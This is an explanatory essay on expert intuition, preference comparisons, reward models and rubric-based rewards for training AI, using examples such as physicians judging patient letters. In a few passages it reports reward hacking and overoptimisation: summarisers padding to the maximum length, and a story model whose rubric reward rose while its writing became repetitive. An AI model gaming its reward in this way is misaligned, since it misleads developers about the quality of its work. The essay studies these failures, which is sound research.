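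One commander led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. The commander didn't know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The commander credited a "sixth sense". According to the researchers, heat, noise and the effect of water normally fit a familiar pattern, and the commander noticed that the pattern had broken.

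A rule would have been little use here. The researchers mention the rule that firefighters should get out if a roof is about to collapse. This is true, but recognising when that is about to happen takes experience.

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision* model. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes it as having a producing step and a judging step. The commander thinks of a plausible action from experience, then imagines carrying it out. If it would work, the commander does it. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it or, if that isn't possible, moves on to the next most plausible action.

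The fire study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. Klein and colleagues didn't score the decisions as right or wrong, and they didn't formally measure whether different researchers would classify them the same way. They also relied on the commanders' memories, and a few of the fires had happened more than five years earlier.

Recognition may also explain why people can appreciate an answer they couldn't have found. Kahneman and Klein describe a word test in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Likewise, strong chess players could see that Bobby Fischer's ideas were right when somebody led them through the moves, even though they couldn't have spotted the patterns themselves. People can judge an answer if it reminds them of a pattern they already have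 in memory, but to find the answer they must recall that pattern without help.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of a career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had studied cases where they are impressively right. When the two compared their evidence, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

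- The environment is regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

The outcome doesn't have to be certain. A good poker player can lose a hand, but over many hands the same kinds of bets pay off. Nor do the conditions guarantee skill, since talent matters too. Here is how they apply to some of the judgements that Kahneman and Klein discuss:

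| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Has the person been able to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse senses that a newborn has an infection | Yes | Yes, from many sick infants |
| A fire commander senses that a house will collapse | Yes | Yes, from many house fires |
| A fire commander judges a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding | Possibly | No, such fires are too rare |
| A trader predicts the price of one share | No, the price already reflects public information | No amount of practice helps |
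| A political expert makes a long-term forecast | No, history is too complex | Feedback is late and ambiguous |

The nurses could detect infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later questioned them patiently and identified some of their cues, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, a physician often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The hunches kept coming true because the physician didn't wash between patients and was infecting them.

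A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Shanteau attributed the difference partly to predictable outcomes and good feedback, which fits the two conditions. But he started with the results and looked for features that explained them, so the lists aren't an independent test.

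Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but bad at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, and that neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell where the expertise ends.

The conditions help explain why peer reviewers agreed so little and predicted citations so badly. A reviewer may judge hundreds of papers over a career and seldom learn which judgements were mistaken. The physician gets better feedback on some parts of a letter than on others. If she approves a wrong date for removing a cast, the patient may turn up on that day and reveal the mistake. But she may never learn that a letter worried a patient who didn't mention it.

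### Judges who are certain and judges who can't explain

If the hospital had waited for its nurses to state a rule, it would have ignored correct warnings about sick infants. An expert's inability to explain a judgement is therefore no evidence that the judgement is wrong. It isn't evidence of deep expertise either, since people who are guessing often can't explain themselves. Even a convincing explanation doesn't show that the judgement is right, because experts, like the people who expected shocks, may be mistaken about the cues they use.

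Confidence is a poor guide too. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that these predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman called this the *illusion of validity*. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the information fits together, even if it is bad.

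Confident people may also skip checks that would take seconds. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% of those at somewhat less selective ones.

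Anyone who relies on a judge therefore needs evidence of how well that judge has assessed similar cases whose outcomes are known. A hospital could test whether a physician catches invented dates by giving the physician letters it has already checked against the records. To test the physician's judgement of tone, it would need to hear from patients. When the outcome never becomes clear, as in the early dispute over gravitational-wave detectors, this evidence doesn't exist, and agreement among experts is only a weak substitute.

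Even an expert with a good record of judging human work may not judge AI-written work as well. The physician learned to judge letters written by colleagues. When a colleague gave a specific date for removing a cast, it had usually come from the patient's notes, so precise detail was a sign of care. An AI system can produce equally precise details that come from no notes at all. Precise detail then misleads her, and she will keep trusting it until she gets feedback on AI-written letters.

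## How do choices between two outputs become a training signal?

A physician who can't state her standard for letters can still apply it. The simplest way to collect her judgement is to show her two drafts and ask which is better. She doesn't have to give a reason or decide what separates a 6 from a 7. Comparisons also help a hospital combine several physicians' judgements, because a physician who gives most letters 8 out of 10 and one who rarely goes above 5 can still prefer the same draft.

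A choice shows only which of two outputs the judge preferred, but an AI system in training needs a score for everything it writes. Psychologists worked out how to calculate scores from choices almost a century ago.

### From choices to scores

Early psychologists studied perception by asking people to compare physical stimuli, for example by judging which of two weights felt heavier. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone showed that such choices can place things on a scale even when there is nothing physical to measure, and he used the method for the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes. The more often people choose A over B, the higher A is relative to B on the scale.

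Thurstone's calculations relied on the normal distribution and were laborious. The backflip experiments used a more convenient model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference d = s(A) − s(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is called the logistic function of d. The probability is one half when the two outputs have equal scores and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

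Suppose physicians prefer draft A to draft B three times in four, which is odds of 3 to 1. In this model, the difference between two drafts' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B. If physicians also prefer B to C three times in four, B scores 1.10 higher than C, and A scores 2.20 higher than C. A difference of 2.20 means odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that physicians would prefer A to C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared the two.

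That prediction can be wrong, because the model reduces everything that affects the choice to a single score for each output. Perhaps A is kinder than C but C is more complete, and physicians choose A over C only six times in ten. No set of three scores fits all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

### Scoring school essays by comparison

Schools have tested this method extensively. The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed that, instead of marking each essay, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two, and a statistical model turns their choices into scores. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites an overview of 16 such exercises with reliabilities between 0.73 and 0.99. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the essays as the judges see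 them. Conventional essay marking is usually less reliable. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough. They also recommend that researchers aim for a reliability of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7.

Some of the highest reliability figures are misleading. To save effort, many exercises use software that pairs essays whose scores so far are similar. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random. One likely reason is that an essay that wins early by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, so few later comparisons can expose the mistake.

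The same thing seems to have happened with real essays. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing only 0.72. Yet the scores from random pairing better predicted how the pupils did in other English assessments.

Benton and Gallacher also tested whether comparing essays makes examiners judge them better. Seventeen other examiners had already marked all 150 essays in the usual way. For each pair in the random exercise, Benton and Gallacher looked up which essay one of these examiners had given the higher mark and counted that as the examiner's choice. Scores from these reconstructed choices predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons.

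Comparison's advantage over a single mark came from having about 13 judgements per essay and a model that corrected for harsh and lenient examiners, not from looking at two essays side by side. Comparison took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted other results only as well as marking every essay twice. These findings come from one study of one kind of essay, and the marking times are rough estimates from a questionnaire.

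Kelly and colleagues likewise find that advocates offer little evidence that people are naturally better at comparing than at scoring. Advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons. They usually leave out his next point, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can tell which of two things is greater but can hardly tell by how much.

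The evidence for comparison is stronger in robotics. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models for simulated robots learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On Atari games, where they had reduced the scores to little more than positive or negative, neither format was consistently better. Comparison seems most useful when judges or tasks don't share a scale, as is usually the case when several physicians judge letters.

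### What one comparison changes

A school needs scores only for the essays its examiners have compared. A developer needs scores for letters that nobody has written yet, so the reward model has to compute a score from the text of a letter. Developers train it to reduce this loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the judge's choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen output beats the other)

The training algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the chosen output's score and lower the other's. The size of the push on each score is 1 minus the probability that the model had given to the actual choice:

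| Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The less probable the model rated a choice, the more that choice changes the scores. Suppose physicians choose A over B three times in four, and the model gives A a probability of 0.75. In every four choices, the three for A each raise its score by 0.25 units, and the one for B lowers it by 0.75. These changes cancel out, so the scores settle 1.10 apart, as in the worked example.

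In a neural network, the same parameters produce every score, so adjusting them to fit the physician's choice between two letters about a broken wrist also changes the scores of letters about knees. A few thousand choices can therefore influence the scores of millions of letters.

This loss is vulnerable to judges' careless slips. If a judge accidentally picks a clip that scores five points below the other, the push is 0.99, almost the maximum. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never gives any choice a probability below 5%. The same slip then produces a push of about 0.11.

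### The backflip experiments

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where a correct scoring formula existed but was hidden from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real formula. People compared clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair. On one task, their choices produced better results than simulated choices that followed the formula exactly, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot standing upright.

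Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert when it learned from real people, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The backflip was a harder kind of test because no formula existed for a good one, so the evidence of success is a video of the robot rather than a score. The researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves, so the experiment shows what people who knew exactly what they wanted could teach, not what hired judges could. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg.

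When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what they wanted. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people correct such behaviour as it appeared.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons to teach the same one-legged robot to do double backflips. Its reward model could take into account what had happened earlier in a clip. A model that scored each moment separately couldn't count rotations, because the robot is in much the same position halfway through the first flip as halfway through the second. A robot trained with that model never learned the double backflip. Even a judge who always chooses correctly may teach nothing if the reward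 model can't represent what she is responding to.

The method also worked for writing. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a language model trained on people's preferences between summaries outperformed a model about nine times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written examples.

However, text takes much longer to compare than robot clips. The random exercise in Benton and Gallacher's study used about 1,000 comparisons of essays around 500 words long. These comparisons averaged 3.5 minutes each and took nearly 60 hours in total, while 900 comparisons of backflips took less than an hour. Comparing letters could take even longer if a physician also has to check each draft against the patient's record.

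### Can a model of an expert beat the expert?

A reward model is a statistical model of its judges, and psychologists were already building simpler models of judges in the 1960s. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. They had seen 11 personality questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to set the weights.

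Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the other nine tenths, they did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

Goldberg attributed this to inconsistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same results differently on two days, but a formula always gives the same answer. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists should also remove most of this inconsistency, and it raised the correlation to 0.35. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings didn't raise it further (0.33), as expected if little inconsistency was left to remove.

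Neither method can correct an error that the judges share. The best possible weighting of the same 11 scores correlated at 0.46 with the diagnoses, well above the averaged ratings. Much of the remaining gap must come from scores that the psychologists as a group weighted wrongly, and a formula fitted to their ratings copies those weights.

It is tempting to conclude that the formulas had captured each psychologist's expertise and removed the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by comparing them with formulas whose weights were random. Dawes kept only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score, for example, still counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlation with the real outcome in five studies:

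| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

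Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

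These results only partly support the use of reward models. A reward model gives the same letter the same score every time, and it can average out the differences between many physicians. But Goldberg and Dawes started with a short list of relevant measurements, which is why even random weights worked. A reward model for letters starts with raw text and has to learn which features are relevant, so it may learn the wrong ones.

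### How much can one choice convey?

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* therefore describes the backflip as taking 900 bits of feedback, about as much as 112 characters of plain text. This was enough because the robot worked out the movements through its own practice.

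Most choices carry less than one bit of information. If a reward model correctly predicts a 90% chance that a judge will choose A, the judge's answer carries 0.47 bits on average. A judge's mistakes also reduce how much a choice reveals about which output is better. If a judge picks the better of two drafts 75% of the time, and either was equally likely to be better, the choice conveys 0.19 bits about which is better. Even a judge who never made a mistake would need at least 873 comparisons to guarantee putting 150 essays in order, because there are about 2^873 possible orders.

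Developers can try to learn more from each comparison by choosing pairs carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

More comparisons average out judges' random mistakes, but they may not supply information that judges can't perceive or express. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely standards that people might want a system to meet, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If all their feedback conveys at most 4 bits about it, Cao's bound implies that the system will pick the wrong standard at least half the time.

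The result depends on the capacity staying fixed however much feedback people give. This assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary noise, since another independent judgement usually adds some information. It is more realistic for shared blind spots. If physicians never notice invented dates, more of their comparisons would add no information about the dates.

### Disagreement, bad drafts and missing reasons

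Very different opinions can produce the same score. At one hospital, each of four physicians might prefer A to B three times in four. At another, three physicians might always prefer A and the fourth always prefer B. If each physician makes the same number of choices, A's score is 1.10 higher than B's at both hospitals. The fourth physician at the second hospital may prefer B as a matter of taste, or because she was the only one who checked the date.

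High reliability doesn't rule out this sort of disagreement. Kelly and colleagues describe a study by McMahon and Jones in which pupils and teachers separately compared accounts of a chemistry experiment. The reliability was 0.89 for the pupils and 0.87 for the teachers, but the pupils valued factual recall most and the teachers valued scientific explanation. Researchers sometimes remove judges whose choices don't fit with the others'. If the method's validity comes from pooling expert opinion, as its advocates argue, removing a judge can mean discarding an expert's opinion because it is different.

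Comparisons also rank two bad drafts as readily as two good ones. Adding five points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. Therefore, no particular score means that a letter is fit to send. A hospital could set a threshold by asking physicians whether they prefer the new draft to letters it has already checked and found acceptable. That only works if the physicians notice what is wrong with the new draft.

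Finally, a choice doesn't show why the judge made it. The physician may prefer a draft because it is kinder, because it is shorter or because the other has the wrong dose. A reward model can learn to distinguish these reasons only if its training data includes pairs in which they would lead to different choices, such as a kinder draft that is also longer. When OpenAI trained models to write summaries, the people judging them tended to prefer longer ones, and the models came to write summaries of the maximum length allowed.

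The missing reasons also matter to the people being judged. When a pupil appeals against a mark, an examiner can use the marking criteria to show where the essay lost points. For appeals under comparative judgement, Pollitt proposes sending the essay out for more comparisons, but Kelly and colleagues point out that these don't show that the judges are using acceptable criteria.

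## Can experts write their judgement down for a machine to apply?

When a physician picks one draft over another, the choice alone doesn't reveal her reasons. The obvious remedy is to ask for them, write them down as a list of criteria, and have a machine apply the list to every new draft. Part of her standard is tacit, so the list will be incomplete, but it might still be useful.

### What experts leave out

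AI researchers tried this in the 1970s with *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Researchers at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, which used several hundred if-then rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its treatments for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. So experts can write down enough of their judgement to be useful in a narrow field. But extracting the rules took so long that engineers named the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

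*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind a skilled performance. It also gives researchers a way to measure what experts leave out when they explain themselves. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Interviews afterwards produced a list of 26 steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. This is how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching:

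| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to years of practice, which make a skill automatic, so that surgeons no longer notice the separate steps. But these figures don't show that the surgeons were unable to describe what they left out. The lists came from interviews with the same three people, so at least one of them had described each missing step once an interviewer asked the right question. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational. Anything that none of the three could express would be missing from the lists, so a study like this can't detect it.

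Good questions help experts describe more of what they do, but not all of it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how surgeons teach an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts left out 73% of the decisions on average while teaching. In interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. If three experts each mentioned two-thirds of the steps independently, together they would cover about 96%. But surgeons with similar training probably leave out many of the same steps, so the real figure would be lower.

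The knowledge that experts reveal in these interviews seems worth teaching. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial in which 26 trainees learned the airway operation through either ordinary teaching or teaching based on interviews with six surgeons. The interview-based group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical checklist, compared with 15.14 for the other group. The trial probably overstates the benefit, because the checklist came from the same interviews and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the interview-based group. A meta-analysis cited in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* also found a large benefit, of 0.87 standard deviations.

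Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that the method takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured. An operation is also an easier case, because it consists of steps that somebody can film. A good letter has no such steps, so the physician would have to list the qualities that make it good.

### Standards that change during grading

Teachers face the same problem when they announce in advance how they will mark an essay. They might, for example, add up separate scores for structure, evidence and style. The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that such schemes can't fully represent an experienced teacher's overall judgement. Sometimes an essay does well on every criterion and still isn't good, or does badly on several and is excellent. The teacher can explain the mismatch only by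 pointing to a quality that wasn't on the list. Adding that quality to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the next essay may be good or bad for another reason that isn't listed.

In earlier work, Sadler distinguished *manifest* criteria, which a teacher consciously applies, from *latent* ones, which come to mind only when work violates them. The physician would never think to write "don't congratulate the patient on the fracture", but she would notice if a letter congratulated the patient.

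Adding up separate scores can also mislead, because one quality can change the value of another. In a letter, a precise date is useful only if it is right. A rubric (a written list of criteria, usually weighted) that scores precision and accuracy separately would still give a wrong date points for being precise. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, regard this as a mathematical flaw in all such schemes. That seems too strong to me, since the rubric's writer can combine the two criteria into one, though nobody can foresee every combination that will matter.

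Dawes's results suggest a reply to Sadler. In those studies, simple sums of a few features predicted outcomes better than experts' overall impressions did, so when a teacher's grade disagrees with the sum of the scores, the teacher may be wrong. Dawes could settle such disagreements by checking students' later grades or patients' diagnoses. But an essay usually has no later outcome to check, so the standard is the considered judgement of good teachers, which a list of criteria can only approximate.

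Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed a similar problem among people who build AI products. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they describe a tool that helps developers write criteria for a language model's outputs and compare a machine grader's verdicts with their own. The nine developers who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have settled them in advance.

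A physician may not think to write "don't invent dates" until she catches an invented date. So it makes sense for experts to write criteria while they read real outputs, and to revise those criteria when the AI system changes, because a new system will make new mistakes.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Training on a rubric usually works like this:

1. Experts write criteria for a request and give each one points, with negative points for faults.
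2. The AI system writes several outputs in response to the request.
3. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria each output meets.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. The result is the reward.
5. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a hospital grades two drafts of a letter against four criteria:

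| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the patient's question | 7 | yes | yes |
| Says when to seek urgent help | 5 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 3 | yes | yes |
| Gives a detail that isn't in the record | −8 | yes | no |
| Total out of 15 | | 7 (47%) | 10 (67%) |

The average reward is 57%, so training makes letters like B more likely and letters like A less likely. If the penalty for an invented detail were only 4 points, A would score 73% and outscore B. If the grader couldn't see the patient's record, it might miss the invented detail and give A full marks. The right criteria therefore also need suitable weights and a grader with the information to apply them.

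*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well language models handle conversations about health, uses this kind of scoring. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets it.

To test whether GPT-4.1 could be trusted with this, the researchers used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and that several physicians had agreed were important. They compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on whether particular replies met the criteria with physicians' verdicts, and compared each physician with the other physicians. They measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it doesn't, so a grader can't score well by always answering "yes". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71,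 where 1 is perfect agreement, and did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

So GPT-4.1 was about as reliable as a physician at deciding whether a reply meets a given criterion. That is a narrower question than whether the reply is good, because it leaves open whether the criteria are the right ones and whether a missing warning deserves 5 points or 10. Agreement could well be lower on the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, which are less clear-cut than the 34 shared ones.

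*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such grades for training. A strong language model, rather than experts, wrote most of the rubrics. It wrote one for each question, guided by a reference answer, and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The trained models scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench than models trained on a single mark from a judge without a rubric. The researchers also compared a reward that added up the points for each criterion with one where the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall mark. The overall mark generally worked better, as Sadler might have expected.

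### Adding criteria during training

An AI system trained against a fixed rubric may learn to score well without writing better. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw this when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum. But when another model compared the stories with those of the untrained model, the trained model's win rate fluctuated without improving consistently. Its stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray non-English fragments.

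Their alternative changes two things. First, the judge compares stories instead of scoring them. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story that beats five of the other seven on plot earns 5/7, or 0.71, for plot. The eight scores always average one half, so the average reward can't rise while the stories stay the same. And if all eight stories would have scored 9 out of 10, the judge still has to pick the better one in each pair.

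Second, training introduces the criteria one at a time. The first is whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps another is added, such as plot, character or pacing, until there are 13, with originality last. The newest criterion supplies half the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, for example, the newest counts for half and each of the others for an eighth.

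Motwani and colleagues chose to add a new criterion after 100 steps, having first trained models on single criteria for 200 steps. Those models kept improving on the criterion they were trained on, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell, a small case of overoptimisation. Adding a criterion at that point changes the training target before quality starts to fall.

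Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, they would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were evidently responding to real differences between the stories.

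The annotators didn't compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence on which part of the method matters comes from AI judges and benchmark scores. This table shows how often each version's stories beat the original model's, and how much each version improved on HealthBench:

| Reward | Win rate for stories | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 8.3% |
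| Scores, criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | not reported |
| Comparisons, criteria added one at a time | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For stories, most of the gain came from using comparisons. Adding the criteria gradually helped only a little more, and on another writing benchmark the fixed rubric with comparisons did slightly better than adding them gradually (82.0 against 80.9). Choosing the order of the criteria carefully didn't seem to matter much either, since three random orders won between 74% and 81% of the time. For health advice, adding criteria gradually made most of the difference and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a grader can check whether a reply lists a drug's side effects, whereas having a clear plot is a matter of degree.

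A weakness of the health result is that its 13 criteria came partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the model trained on something close to the test. Even so, the model scored slightly higher when trained on these general criteria (14.6%) than when trained on the criteria physicians had written for each conversation (13.5%).

The criteria for stories would be familiar to a writing teacher. One is whether the story evokes "a genuine emotional response", which no machine could check by following a rule. The criterion directs the judge's attention, but the judge still has to recognise a genuine emotional response. A rubric like this divides one large tacit judgement into 13 smaller ones without turning it into explicit rules.

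### Finding words for someone else's judgement

If experts can't explain what they do, perhaps others can work it out by watching them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on replies to children's mistakes in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their reasoning as a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to work out the experts' thinking. It produced a list of steps, such as first acknowledging the pupil's effort.

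They then tested each account as guidance, first for GPT-4o and then for 85 to 99 people per group who had never tutored mathematics. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10. In the last column, a negative number means that the novices scored higher than the experts:

| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account | 0.47 | 0.43 |
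| GPT-4o's account, without seeing any conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account, inferred from the conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The inferred account was the most helpful in both tests, but its advantage over the experts' account was mainly in how caring the replies were. It did not make the replies significantly more useful in either test. About 60% of the replies by novices who used the inferred account began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", which is an easy habit to pick up from a list. The experts' account mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on a college website's general advice on correcting students scored about the same overall as those based on the inferred account, but were less useful.

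The title also claims more than the experiments show. Experienced tutors' ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). GPT-4o with the inferred account outscored the experts it was supposed to learn from, so the scores can't measure how faithfully the account describes the experts' thinking. The study does show that a model can turn examples of expert work into advice that novices can follow, in a fraction of the time that interviews take.

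Zou and Xu first tried a rubric that broke literary quality into six main dimensions, which were divided into smaller ones. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but they couldn't say which dimension was at fault. The researchers then gave up on the rubric and switched to recorded conversations in which an interviewer presses an expert to explain a particular creative choice. An hour yields 10 to 20 explanations, and they trained a small language model on about 100 of them.

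They left out three kinds of knowledge. They excluded personal taste, such as an author's dislike of second-person narration, because it doesn't generalise, and working habits, such as writing the ending first, because these don't explain why a choice is good. The third kind, "pure sensory intuition", is the only one they left out because they considered it inexpressible. Their example is the judgement that "this sentence doesn't read right", which they think nobody can turn into reusable reasoning.

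The evidence that the training worked is weak. On 20 pairs of literary options, the trained model distinguished the better option from the worse one more sharply than before (p = 0.041), and on 20 factual pairs it showed no such change. The researchers tested seven versions of the model from different stages of training and chose the one with the best result, so the p-value is unconvincing. Nobody evaluated any stories the model wrote. Zou and Xu argue that such an evaluation wasn't necessary, because a language model uses the same network to judge and to write, so improving one must improve the other, but the generation-verification gap is evidence against that.

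### Judging well and writing a bad standard

AI systems increasingly write the rubrics, answer keys and tests that developers use to train other AI systems. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that can apply a standard can also write it out in full. In their simplest task, they gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. They scored both with F1, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid words and few invalid ones. The largest version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing, and the smallest scored 0.60 and 0.26.

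The models could state each rule but couldn't reliably list all the words it covered in one go. When Chen and colleagues asked three of them to write each rule as a short program and ran the programs on the words, the scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, its listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, presumably because it could go through the words one by one.

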